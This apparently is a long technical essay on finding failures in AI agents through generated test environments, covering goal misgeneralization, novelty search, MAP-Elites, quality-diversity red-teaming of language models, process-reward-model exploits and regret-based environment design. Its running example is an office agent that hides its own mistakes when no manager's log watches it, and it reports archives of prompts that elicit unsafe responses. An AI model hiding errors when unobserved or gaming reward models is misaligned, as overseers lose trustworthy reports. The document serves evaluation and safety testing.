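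Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Their agent missed the coin less often than they would expect from an agent that couldn't see it, so it may have learned a slight preference for coins.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000 levels, agents became much better at going after it than agents trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always in the same place. Randomizing a larger share of levels helped more.

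### Factors that stay fixed unnoticed

CoinRun's generator varied the length and height of each section and the number of obstacles, but it always put the coin at the end of the level, as Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues describe in their paper. Fixing a factor is normal, but it limits the conclusion. Here, the results show that the agent can finish levels that have the coin at the end. Someone who forgets that the position was fixed could wrongly conclude that the agent fetches coins wherever they are.

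Features that stay constant across training environments can be harder to spot than a coin's position. In another game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, the agent earns rewards by opening chests with keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

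The length of an episode can be a hidden constant too. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes mostly avoided this mistake.

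Shah and colleagues found a similar fault in the language model Gopher. They gave it ten examples of arithmetic problems, each with exactly two unknown quantities whose values it had to request. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied, "What's 6?" A suite of office tasks with exactly one planted error each would similarly hold the number of errors constant.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines when a level distinguishes the intended goal, such as fetching the coin, from a *proxy goal*, such as reaching the right-hand end. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal. It is *distinguishing* if some best way of pursuing the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount C.

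Scores run from 0 to 1, and in practice training gets only within some small distance ε of the best possible average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if distinguishing levels make up no more than a share ε of training levels, an agent can pursue the proxy everywhere and still count as successfully trained. If distinguishing levels then make up a larger share β of real use, that agent can score more than β × C below the best possible.

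For example, suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training gets within 0.02 of the best score. Ignoring the coin lowers the score by at most 0.01, which is within the 0.02 tolerance. If 90% of levels in real use are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same agent can lose more than 0.45.

The theorem shows only that the wrong goal can survive training. In CoinRun, varying 2% of levels made a large difference. But in a maze game where the agent looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using the top right corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. There seems to be no general rule for how much variation is enough.

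An average score can also hide failures in a few distinguishing environments. Suppose an agent completes 98% of ordinary levels, and 2% of the test levels have the coin somewhere else. If it misses all of those coins, its overall score falls only to about 96%. Testers have to score such levels separately to notice the problem.

To find hidden constants, testers can list what all their environments have in common and ask, for each item, whether keeping it fixed could let a faulty agent pass for a sound one. For the office generator, the list would include the manager and the automatic log. Testers can then change only one item and compare the agent's actions before and after. The item determines which result is a bad sign. An agent that seeks coins should change its route when the coin moves, so an unchanged route is a bad sign. Removing the log should not affect whether an agent admits its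 mistakes, so testers should worry if it does.

This only works for constants that somebody thinks to list. After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, they still didn't know whether the agent was running to the right or heading for the wall that had always stood beside the coin. They had to make the wall permeable to find out. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept running.

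## Novelty search and quality-diversity archives

Langosco and colleagues exposed the wrong goal because they thought of moving the coin. Testers who have no particular fault in mind could use a program to search for revealing environments instead. A simple search scores each environment by how badly the agent behaves in it and keeps altering those that produce the worst behavior, but it fails when the route to a serious failure runs through environments where the agent behaves no worse than before. If an agent hides mistakes only when the log is gone and the deadline is short, removing the log alone changes nothing, so a search that keeps only improvements will discard that environment.

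*Novelty search* ignores the score and rewards only being different from what came before.

### Searching for difference

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested novelty search on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network controlled each robot, and the program made new controllers by altering earlier ones. For comparison, they ran an ordinary search that rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit. The mazes had dead ends that came close to the exit, so a robot stuck in one could score better than a robot partway along the real route. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive.

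Novelty search scores a robot by how far its behavior lies from the nearest earlier behaviors:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the new behavior, μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbors, and dist is the distance between their descriptors. The neighbors come from the current population and an archive of behaviors that were novel when they appeared. The robots with the highest ρ become the starting points for new ones. In the mazes, the only descriptor was the robot's final position.

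For example, suppose office episodes are described by their number of steps, with k = 2, and earlier episodes took 10, 11, 12 and 30 steps. A new episode of 11 steps has neighbors at distances 0 and 1, so ρ = 0.5. An episode of 20 steps has neighbors at distances 8 and 9, so ρ = 8.5. The search would continue from the 20-step episode, whether or not the agent did anything wrong in it.

In the harder of two mazes, 39 of 40 novelty search runs produced a robot that reached the exit. Rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 runs, and picking robots at random succeeded in 4. In the easier maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness always succeeded, but rewarding closeness took about three times as many trials.

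Novelty search doesn't have to try every possible controller, because many controllers finish in the same place and a maze has a limited number of places. But the result depends heavily on the descriptor. When the descriptor is the finishing place, the search tends to reach the exit, because the exit is one of the places a controller can finish. A search for new average speeds might never have reached it.

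### MAP-Elites, step by step

Novelty search doesn't rank results by quality, so it may find a new kind of failure and never look for a serious example of it. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) describes a family of methods that search for a collection that is as varied as possible, in which each member is as good as possible for its kind.

The best-known method in this family is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It fills a grid of descriptor cells. Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity*, describe the procedure:

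1. Generate some random candidates and measure the quality and descriptors of each.
2. Put each candidate in the cell that matches its descriptors. If the cell is already occupied, keep only the better of the two.
3. Pick a stored candidate at random, with every filled cell equally likely, and alter it or combine it with another.
4. Measure the result, place it by the same rule, and repeat until the budget runs out.

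When testers search for failures, "quality" means severity, and the archive holds the worst known example of each kind. In a small example with invented numbers, a search over office environments uses a grid of six cells, one for each combination of task length (short or long) and number of tools used (1, 2–3, or 4 or more).

| Environment | Origin | Cell | Severity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
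| A | Random | Short, 1 tool | 0.2 | Stored |
| B | Random | Long, 2–3 tools | 0.5 | Stored |
| C | A with an extra tool | Short, 2–3 tools | 0.1 | Stored |
| D | C with a longer task | Long, 2–3 tools | 0.7 | Replaces B |
| E | A with a new deadline | Short, 1 tool | 0.1 | Discarded |

Three of the six cells are now full, so *archive coverage* is 50%. The *QD-score* is the sum of the qualities in the filled cells, here 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.0. Environment C is the mildest of the three in the archive, and a search for severity alone would have dropped it. MAP-Elites kept C because its cell was empty, and C led to D, the worst failure in the archive.

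The QD-score is convenient for comparing two searches on the same grid, but it is a poor measure of danger because ten cells with a severity of 0.1 each add as much to the score as one cell with a severity of 1.0.

### Game levels, and a free plot

Gravina and colleagues describe how Khalifa, Green and others used MAP-Elites in 2019 to make short Super Mario scenes. Eight yes-or-no descriptors recorded whether a program that played the scene had triggered particular game mechanics, such as jumping, giving 2⁸ = 256 cells. The search looked for the simplest scene in each cell that the program could finish. It also kept unplayable scenes in a separate group within each cell, because altering one can produce a good playable scene. On average, the search filled about 100 cells.

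The finished archive is a plot of the output over chosen measures, so it serves as an expressive range analysis without generating a separate sample. It can also show that some descriptors depend on each other. In these scenes Mario can't kill an enemy without jumping, which rules out the 64 cells with a kill and no jump, a quarter of the grid. The search therefore filled about 100 of at most 192 possible cells, or 52%, compared with 39% of the whole grid.

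This plot doesn't show how often the generator produces each kind of example, because an archive records only the best one found in each cell. Smith and Whitehead found Launchpad's unintended bias toward straight levels from a peak in frequency, which a MAP-Elites grid would have hidden.

Coverage also depends on how finely the designers divide the grid. Gravina and colleagues warn that small cells are hard to fill, while large ones can hide interesting examples because each cell keeps only its best. This is a problem for failure search because if two unrelated failure modes fall in the same cell, the archive keeps only the more severe one.

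### Archives of language-model failures

Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues brought MAP-Elites to language-model safety in 2024 with Rainbow Teaming, which builds an archive of prompts that get a model to respond unsafely. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) describes a successor that uses a grid of risk categories by prompt styles. Rainbow Teaming keeps one prompt per cell, while RainbowPlus keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold. Against one model, RainbowPlus produced 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 from Rainbow Teaming.

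The diversity score hardly changed. Dang and colleagues calculated it from one prompt per cell, so it can't show whether the other ten thousand prompts are varied or near-copies. It also measures only how many words the prompts share. Each cell counts once toward coverage, however many prompts it holds. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model that writes the prompts.

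Coverage can also stop growing while most of the grid is empty. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, filled 36 of 216 cells. Growth stopped around round 20 of 30, which Mitra takes to mean that the budget was sufficient. The plateau may equally mean that the program's ways of altering prompts could not reach the other 180 cells.

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of the 2026 comparisons, in *Manifold of Failure*. They scored prompts from 0 to 1 on two features of their wording and divided each scale into 25 intervals, which gives 625 cells. Two language models rated how harmful each response was, also from 0 to 1. MAP-Elites and four other methods, including random prompts, PAIR and TAP, each had 15,000 queries. PAIR uses a language model to refine a prompt repeatedly, and TAP branches into a tree of refinements.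 The table gives the share of cells filled and, in brackets, the number of cells with a harm score above 0.5.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.3% (30) | 0.8% (3) | 9.0% (0) |
| TAP | 41.8% (255) | 25.6% (68) | 30.1% (0) |
| PAIR | 61.4% (291) | 63.2% (73) | 58.6% (0) |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% (370) | 36.3% (146) | 72.3% (0) |

The remaining method, GCG, uses the target model's internal gradients. Munshi and colleagues report 173 harmful cells for it on Llama-3-8B but a coverage of 7.2%. That coverage would be only 45 cells, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

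On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled far more cells than MAP-Elites but found half as many harmful ones. A tester who compared coverage alone would have picked the search that missed more. The QD-score can mislead in the same way. GPT-5-Mini's archive has about 452 filled cells with a mean score of 0.47, which add up to 213, while GPT-OSS-20B's has 227 cells with a mean of 0.73, which add up to 166. The model with no harmful cells gets the higher total. (The text of the paper calls GPT-5-Mini's total the lowest, but its own table agrees with this arithmetic.)

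Munshi and colleagues call these figures behavioral coverage, but both descriptors come from the prompt, not the response. A full row of the grid means that the prompts varied, but the model may have answered them all alike. Coverage nevertheless differs a lot between models, which is odd because a prompt's cell doesn't depend on which model answers it. Part of the explanation may be a setting that admits a prompt to an empty cell only if its harm score reaches 0.05. If so, some cells are empty because the search never reached them and others because the model behaved well on the prompts tried there, which are opposite findings for a safety argument.

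GPT-5-Mini's scores never rose above 0.50 under any method. Munshi and colleagues attribute this to strong alignment, but the scoring may also contribute. The settings appear to weight the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and their confidence equally. If so, a response that both judges call safe could not score above 0.5.

Coverage can vary widely between runs of the same search. Munshi and colleagues ran smaller searches of 3,000 queries on five more models, three times each. Coverage was 23.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, and 24.3% for Llama 4 Maverick, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

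### What coverage can certify

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) ask what testers can conclude from an archive. A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, and developers use the scores to train an AI or choose between its answers. Shihab and Afrin edited correct solutions to school math problems so that the final answer was wrong, and counted an *exploit* whenever the edited solution scored higher than the correct one.

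Their grid has 25 cells, five kinds of edit by five sizes. For each problem, MAP-Elites started from one edit of each kind and then tried 40 alterations. Shihab and Afrin distinguish three figures that people tend to run together:

- *Visitation coverage* is the share of cells in which the search scored at least one valid candidate.
- *Exploit coverage* is the share in which it found an exploit.
- *Robustness coverage* is the share in which, after a repair, somebody has established an upper limit on how bad an exploit can be.

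A search that finds no misbehavior in a cell raises only visitation coverage, because a better search might still find some there. The office generator's coverage of 46 out of 50 cells is also visitation coverage.

*Diverse Prompts* (Santos, Julia and Nascimento, 2025) used MAP-Elites to find good prompts for ordinary reasoning tasks. On a set of logic puzzles, the search filled 84% to 100% of the cells, depending on the model, but only 20% of the cells held a prompt that solved more than 55% of the puzzles.

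Shihab and Afrin tested the model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 107 problems and found 44 exploits when they averaged its step scores. The exploits filled 10 of the 25 cells, and the largest raised the score by 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used the lowest step score instead, only one exploit remained. A second model, from the RLHFlow project, had exploits in all 25 cells, but the largest raised the score by only 0.005. The Qwen model's largest exploit was therefore more than 50 times as severe, although its exploits filled only 40% of the cells.

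A third model had zeros in every cell because the program that read its scores had failed and returned the same value each time. Shihab and Afrin caught the failure and excluded the run, which would otherwise have looked like perfect robustness.

They also prove that the share of repaired cells can't limit the severity of the worst one left. Suppose every cell contains an exploit of the same severity, and somebody repairs 24 of the 25 perfectly. Coverage is then 96%, but the worst exploit is as bad as before. Coverage does limit the number of bad cells, since at 96% at most 4% of cells can still exceed the repaired level. But that 4% is a share of the grid, and in real use one cell might account for most of the situations an agent meets. Shihab and Afrin give a version that weights each cell by its frequency, for testers who know the frequencies.

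A simulated search ran MAP-Elites on a grid of 576 cells with known severities, the worst being 1. Whenever MAP-Elites reached a cell, the simulation set its severity to 0.0167.

| Evaluations | Coverage | Worst severity left |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 |

Between 500 and 1,000 evaluations the search reached more than a quarter of the grid, and the worst case did not improve at all.

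A limit on the worst case needs a different kind of evidence:

worst severity ≤ ε + L × r

Here ε is the worst severity among the examples the testers have checked, r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest checked example, and L is the most that severity can change per unit of distance. Checking more examples lowers the limit only if it shrinks r. Shihab and Afrin tried the formula on the Qwen archive with ε = 0.02 and an estimated L of 0.46. Checking the top 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells left r at 1 and the limit at 0.48, because at least one kind of edit remained entirely unchecked. Checking all 25 lowered the limit to 0.02.

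They stress that none of these numbers is a guarantee. Their L is the largest ratio they observed, and the true one may be higher. They measure distances between cells, but the theorem needs distances between complete attacks, and two edits in the same cell can differ substantially. For agent environments, the assumption behind L seems even less likely to hold, because a small change, such as removing the manager's log, could greatly alter the agent's behavior.

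Random edits and a plain run through every cell both filled more of this grid than MAP-Elites did. With the same 45 evaluations per problem, each found exploits in 48% of the cells, compared with 40% for MAP-Elites. A search for the single worst exploit reached 12%. MAP-Elites' lower coverage is unsurprising, since 45 evaluations are enough to try all 25 cells, and it might do better on a grid too large to list.

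Retraining the Qwen model on exploits from the archive reduced the number of problems with an exploit from 8 to between 2 and 4 in a set of 54 new problems. But the worst remaining exploit kept more than half of its original severity, and retraining on randomly found exploits worked at least as well. All 20 exploits that the search found for this experiment came from a single kind of edit. They look like one failure mode, and Shihab and Afrin could not test whether the repair carries over to exploits from other kinds of edit. They also planned a search using a language model that could invent its own edits, but did not run it.

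### Cells that nobody defined

Even perfect coverage applies only to the cells the designers defined. Pugh and colleagues classify a maze robot's behavior by which of four directions it mostly faced during each fifth of its run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. They point out that a search could find every combination without ever reaching the exit. The office suite's grid of steps and tools also does not include the manager's log.

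One response is to let a program learn the descriptors, so that nobody has to name the features in advance. Gravina and colleagues describe DeLeNoX, which generates spaceship shapes by novelty search and trains a neural network to compress them into a few numbers, which serve as the descriptors for the next round. But the network can learn only from differences among the shapes it receives. Similarly, a network trained on offices that all have a log can't learn a descriptor for whether an office has one.

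Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, replace the grid with groups of similar prompts that form during the search. They compared two measures of similarity, one based on numerical summaries of meaning and one based on whether a model predicts that each prompt implies the other. When applied to the same 3,139 prompts, the first measure produced groups that mostly kept to one topic. The second, combined with a method that links prompts through chains of neighbors, produced a few large groups of mixed topics. Designers therefore still influence the groups, but by choosing the similarity measure instead of a grid's axes. In live searches of 2,000 evaluations, the best prompts grew more alike in meaning under every setup, and keeping more groups did not reliably prevent this. Shelar and Desell caution that a difference in text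 doesn't establish a difference in the model's behavior.

Descriptors taken from behavior avoid that last problem. *DEI* (2026), a study of small programs that fight over a shared computer memory, places each program partly by the share of memory it touches during a battle. With a descriptor like this, or like Beukman and colleagues' action strings, a new company name alone would not count as variety.

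These methods still depend on someone recording the right behavior, and on environments that allow it. Suppose testers record whether the agent made a mistake that only it could see, and whether its report was accurate. In the office suite, both cells with an unseen mistake are empty, so the testers learn that they never gave the agent a chance to conceal one. If they then plant such mistakes and thousands of episodes produce accurate reports while the cell for inaccurate ones stays empty, they have real evidence of honesty. They would have to count the episodes separately, since the archive keeps only one per cell. Using an archive this way is much better than counting steps and tools, but someone has to suspect concealment first.

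The remaining option is to keep adding dimensions. Pugh and colleagues had some success with searches that use two sets of descriptors at once. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) notes that choosing descriptors normally takes an expert, and instead generates many by sampling. This could find a feature that no tester would have listed, but only if the sampling process can produce it.

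Each yes-or-no feature added to the grid doubles the number of cells, so filling the grid soon becomes impossible. Ten such features turn a 25-cell grid into one with 25,600 cells, more than the 15,000 queries that Munshi and colleagues gave each method. Gravina and colleagues mention a technique that keeps the number of cells fixed regardless of the number of dimensions, but each cell then groups together more environments that differ from one another.

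However, testers can benefit from extra descriptors without filling the grid. They can score their records of the 30,000 office episodes on hundreds of sampled features, with no new runs. Any feature that has the same value in every episode is a hidden constant. Most will be harmless, but if one is "the manager can see every action", the testers can change it.

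## Whether open-ended generation keeps producing new challenges

A MAP-Elites search has no new cells to reach once its grid is full. *Open-ended* generation is supposed to have no such limit. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim as a process that keeps producing and solving more diverse and complex challenges for as long as it has computing power. The inspiration is evolution, which produced both leaves high in trees and giraffes that can reach them, and has continued for billions of years.

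### Obstacle courses that get harder

The original version appeared in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019). POET creates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, and it trains neural networks to control the walker at the same time. A run starts with one flat course and one untrained network. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Randomly change courses whose walkers already do well, for example by widening the gaps.
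2. Try a copy of the old course's walker on each new course, and keep the course only if the walker scores between 50 and 300. (A walker solves a course if it reaches the end with at least 230 points.)
3. Give priority to the courses that differ most from earlier ones.
4. Train each walker on its own course.
5. Regularly try each walker on the other courses. If it beats a course's own walker, a copy of it takes over there.

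The easier courses and the exchange of walkers mattered. Wang and colleagues trained walkers from scratch on three courses that POET had created and solved, with five runs per course. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below 230. Walkers lose 100 points for falling, so these learned to stand still in front of the first big obstacle.

POET defines a course by only five features: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps, and ground roughness. Each has a maximum value, so the program eventually runs out of new courses.

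### Counting new challenges

Enhanced POET removes this limit by generating the terrain with a small neural network, which takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The network can gain nodes and connections during a run, so the terrain can in theory take any shape.

To tell whether a course is new without measuring stumps and gaps, Wang and colleagues compare how the walkers rank on different courses. A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but may come first on a course with high stumps. The program tries all current and past walkers on a course and converts their ranks to numbers from −0.5 to 0.5. With three walkers, a flat course might give (0.5, 0, −0.5) and a stumpy one (−0.5, 0, 0.5), which are about 1.41 apart. A course's novelty is its average distance from the five most similar courses.

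In the office generator, changing the company name would probably leave the ranking of agents unchanged, so this method would correctly classify the renamed office as not new. But if agents are ranked only on how well they do their clerical work, it would also classify an office without the manager's log as not new. Ranking agents by how honestly they report mistakes could reveal the difference.

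Wang and colleagues measure progress over a whole run with ANNECS, the number of novel environments that the system has created and solved. A course counts only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the walkers produced so far and a walker eventually solves it.

Wang and colleagues ran each version five times for 60,000 iterations, which took Enhanced POET about 12 days on 750 processor cores. The original POET's count leveled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count rose almost in a straight line to the end, though slightly more slowly after 30,000 iterations. They attribute the slowdown to harder courses that take longer to solve. They expect the count to flatten eventually, because there is a limit to the obstacle courses the walker can physically cross.

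The two versions differ in their terrain, their measure of novelty and their rule for exchanging walkers, so the curves alone don't show which change caused the difference between them. But Wang and colleagues also tested the new measure and the new rule separately on the old terrain. Each produced about the same diversity as before, using 82% more computation in one case and 20% less in the other. So the richer terrain probably kept the count rising. Similarly, a better search through the office generator's settings would never remove the log.

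A rising count is also weak evidence that the novelty is broad. In both versions, the walker's task on every course is to get from left to right without falling over. The count depends on the walkers continuing to learn, but testers normally examine a finished agent, so an environment that it can't solve today would never be counted.

### Searching for regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 points suit only this walking game. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, propose a criterion that works for any task with a score. They look for environments with high *regret*:

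regret = best achievable score − agent's score

Three invented mazes show how it works:

| Maze | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal behind a long detour | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A program that only tries to make the agent fail would wall off the goal completely, which teaches the agent nothing. Walls placed at random are usually too easy to get around because they rarely form a proper maze. Regret is the gap between how well the agent does and how well it could do, so selecting for high regret favors mazes with a detour the agent could manage but currently handles badly.

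The best achievable score in an environment is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. In their method, PAIRED, a program designs environments and both agents attempt them. The estimated regret is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average score. The designer and the second agent train to increase this regret, while the first agent trains to reduce it.

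Dennis and colleagues prove that an agent with the smallest possible worst-case regret succeeds wherever success is possible. The proof assumes that a single policy can do this and that scores for success and failure are far enough apart. It also describes an ideal end point that training may never reach. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) say the critical weakness of such methods is that the environment designer is difficult to train.

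Their own method, ACCEL, has no trained designer. It keeps a store of high-regret levels, trains the agent on them, makes small random edits to them, and adds the edited levels that also have high regret. It estimates regret from how far the agent's rewards exceed its predictions. ACCEL builds on PLR, an earlier method that picks high-regret levels from a random generator but doesn't edit them.

ACCEL started from empty rooms and produced mazes with more walls and longer routes than the other methods did. Its agents solved nearly all of a set of unfamiliar mazes designed by people, while PLR, the next best method, solved less than 80%. In the walking game, ACCEL reached courses about as complex as POET's using less than 0.05% of the simulated steps POET used.

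ACCEL assumes that a small edit changes regret only a little, so that other high-regret levels lie close to the ones it has found. This seems reasonable when the edit moves one block in a maze, but riskier when it removes the log from an office.

### How regret can narrow the search

A program that ranks levels by regret can keep choosing ones where the agent has no way to improve. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two identical doors, and the agent has time to open only one. Someone who knew the right door would always win, but the agent can win only half the time, so its regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains. In another level, the agent scores 0.6 and could learn to score 0.9, a regret of 0.3. The program will keep choosing the doors because their regret is higher. The same would happen with a simulated office where the manager wants one of two report formats but never says which.

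Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem regret stagnation. They found that most of the levels ACCEL chose in the walking game were easy or moderate throughout training. They suggest that regret the agent can't reduce could keep the agent on these levels, but they did not measure how much of the regret was irreducible.

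One remedy is to reward novelty as well as regret, and to measure novelty by the agent's experience. *Generalization through Diversity* (2023) compares how often the agent visits each situation in two levels. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one set of visits would have to move to match the other. If the agent splits its time equally between positions 1 and 2 in one level, and between positions 4 and 5 in another, the distance is 3. Two levels that differ only in places the agent never goes have a distance of 0.

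Teoh and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this method, called DIPLR. It has to compare every pair of stored levels, which is slow. It also ignores levels no longer in the store, so a level can seem new even though the agent has often met similar ones.

Their alternative, CENIE, fits a statistical model to a record of the agent's recent situations and actions. It then asks how likely the model finds each step of an episode in a new level:

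novelty = −(1/T) × Σ log p(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the agent's situation and action at step t, p(xₜ) is the probability density that the model assigns to them, and T is the number of steps. The score is higher when the steps are more unusual. CENIE combines this score with regret to choose training levels.

Adding CENIE improved both PLR and ACCEL. The table gives some of the results.

| Result | Regret only | With CENIE |
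|---|---|---|
| PLR: share of large mazes solved | under 10% | nearly 50% |
| PLR: coverage of situations and actions, walking game | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| ACCEL: coverage of situations and actions, walking game | 42.5% | 47.6% |

ACCEL with CENIE also did better than plain ACCEL in all eight smaller test mazes and in five of six walking tests, but the two were about equal on the large mazes. Teoh and colleagues also found that the best CENIE version beat DIPLR in the walking game and a car-racing game. The coverage figures depend on how they mapped the agent's experiences in two dimensions and divided the map into cells, so the exact percentages mean less than the differences between them.

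CENIE's formula averages over the steps of an episode, which is a problem for safety tests because a single unusual step has little effect on the score. Suppose the record includes the text of the agent's reports, and an office episode has 40 steps. In 39 of them the agent does familiar clerical work, and each contributes 2.3 to the sum. In the remaining step it writes a false sentence in its report, which is unusual enough to contribute 9. The novelty score is about 2.47, barely above the 2.3 of an ordinary episode. Testers could instead score each episode by its most unusual step. They would also need to keep old episodes, since CENIE discards them and may later count the same behavior as new.

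### Language models as inventors

All of these programs alter features that somebody supplied. OMNI-EPIC (Faldor and colleagues, 2024) instead has a language model write the code for each new environment and its reward. Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents* that OMNI-EPIC can in principle create any task a computer can simulate. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026) explain in *DÉJÀQ* that such systems favor tasks on which the agent is making progress and use a language model to judge whether a task is interesting or new.

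This removes the fixed list of features that stopped the original POET. A language model that writes office environments could delete the log, add a second manager, or invent a colleague who asks for a favor. But the model won't necessarily write such environments, and the choice now depends partly on what another language model rates as interesting.

Yeo and colleagues use language models to edit furnished rooms for a simulated household robot. One model looks at a map of the robot's path and lists concerns, such as passing too close to furniture, even if the robot reached its goal. Another model then moves or turns objects to make the room harder in that respect, and an ordinary program stops objects from overlapping. This is closer to safety testing than most work on training, because a successful episode can still raise a concern. So far it is only a proof of concept. Yeo and colleagues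 show an example of a modified room with narrower passages, but they have not trained a robot on such rooms or compared the method with others.

*DÉJÀQ* reports results for math problems, not environments. A language model rewrites problems while it trains on them, and a MAP-Elites archive sorts them by setting, such as scientific or environmental. The model can change a problem's setting, add irrelevant details, or alter the mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model improved substantially more with these rewrites than with ordinary training or with a selection of existing problems.

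Some of this variety is superficial. In one original problem, the task is to find how long a fog bank takes to cover a city 72 miles wide if it covers 9 miles in 256 minutes. The rewritten version changes the city to an experimental field and the miles to kilometers, so the answer is still 2,048 minutes, by the same calculation. A more substantial rewrite makes the fog slow down steadily to half its starting speed, which requires different reasoning.

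Röpke and colleagues filter out rewrites that share too much wording with the original. In a test generator, a filter like this could do the opposite of what testers want. It would accept an office with a new company, colleagues and file names, but it might discard as a near-copy an office where the only change was removing the log.

To stop errors from building up, the program also avoids problems that have already been rewritten many times and regularly replaces part of the archive with problems from the original set. These precautions make sense when every problem needs a correct answer, but by design they keep the archive close to where it started. The same tradeoff applies to test generators, because an environment that is too strange may be broken or may confuse the judge.

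### Language models as judges of novelty

If a language model decides what counts as new, an archive can keep growing without becoming much more diverse. Ishida, Makino and Sugiura found this in *QD-Rec* (October 2026), which studied recommendations rather than test environments. Their system recommends items such as research papers or companies to acquire, and gives a reason for each. A language model compares each new recommendation with the three most similar ones in the archive. If it judges the new one to be novel, the system adds it. Otherwise, the new one replaces its nearest neighbor only if it wins a comparison of quality.

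Each run had 1,000 evaluations. The archive kept growing throughout, but its diversity changed little after about the first 100. Ishida and colleagues measured diversity as the average difference in meaning between all pairs of recommendations, calculated from numerical summaries of the text. They think the judge kept finding recommendations that differed from their neighbors but fell within the range the archive already covered.

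In one set of runs that produced recommendations for a researcher interested in open-ended search, the final archives held 730 on average. A test developer could likewise collect 730 environments that a language model had certified as novel, but that number would not be evidence of broad coverage, because they might cover no more than the first few dozen did.

The archive could still have gained something new and important while the curve stayed flat, because a single unusual entry barely changes an average over all pairs. If an archive has 730 entries with an average difference of 0.50, adding one entry that differs from all the others by 1.0 raises the average only to about 0.501. Adding the one office without a log would have a similarly small effect.

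The diversity score also depends heavily on the model that writes the summaries. When Ishida and colleagues repeated an experiment on company acquisitions with a different summary model, the score rose from 0.318 to 0.518. They warn that scores are comparable only when the same model wrote the summaries. A safety team that reports a diversity score should therefore explain how it calculated the score and show how the score changed as the suite grew.

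### Competent agents in easy environments

These systems mostly look for environments that help an agent learn, and those aren't necessarily the ones where it misbehaves. *DÉJÀQ* makes the criterion explicit with a score called learnability:

learnability = p × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that the model solves the problem. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. An agent that completes 99% of its office tasks gives an average office a score of about 0.01, so the search would move on to harder work. Regret also steers the search away from easy tasks, because it is zero when an agent does a task perfectly. POET likewise discards courses that are too easy.

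But the invented office agent can hide a mistake in even the simplest spreadsheet. Agents may have more opportunities to hide mistakes in tasks they complete easily, because nobody checks the results.

Testers can redefine p as the chance that the agent behaves safely, but then the rarity of misbehavior is a problem again. The office agent hides one unseen mistake in 20, so in an office with such a mistake p is 0.95 and learnability is 0.0475. The search has to estimate p from a few episodes. With eight episodes, the agent has a 66% chance of reporting every mistake honestly, in which case the estimated learnability is exactly 0 and the search drops an environment that testers need.

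Regret can still be useful for testing a finished agent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a search for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated soccer. MADRID divides the field into 160 cells by the position of the ball. For each cell, it keeps the situations in which TiZero does worst compared with other trained players. This comparison helps separate TiZero's faults from situations that are hopeless for any player. One weakness MADRID found involves the offside rule.

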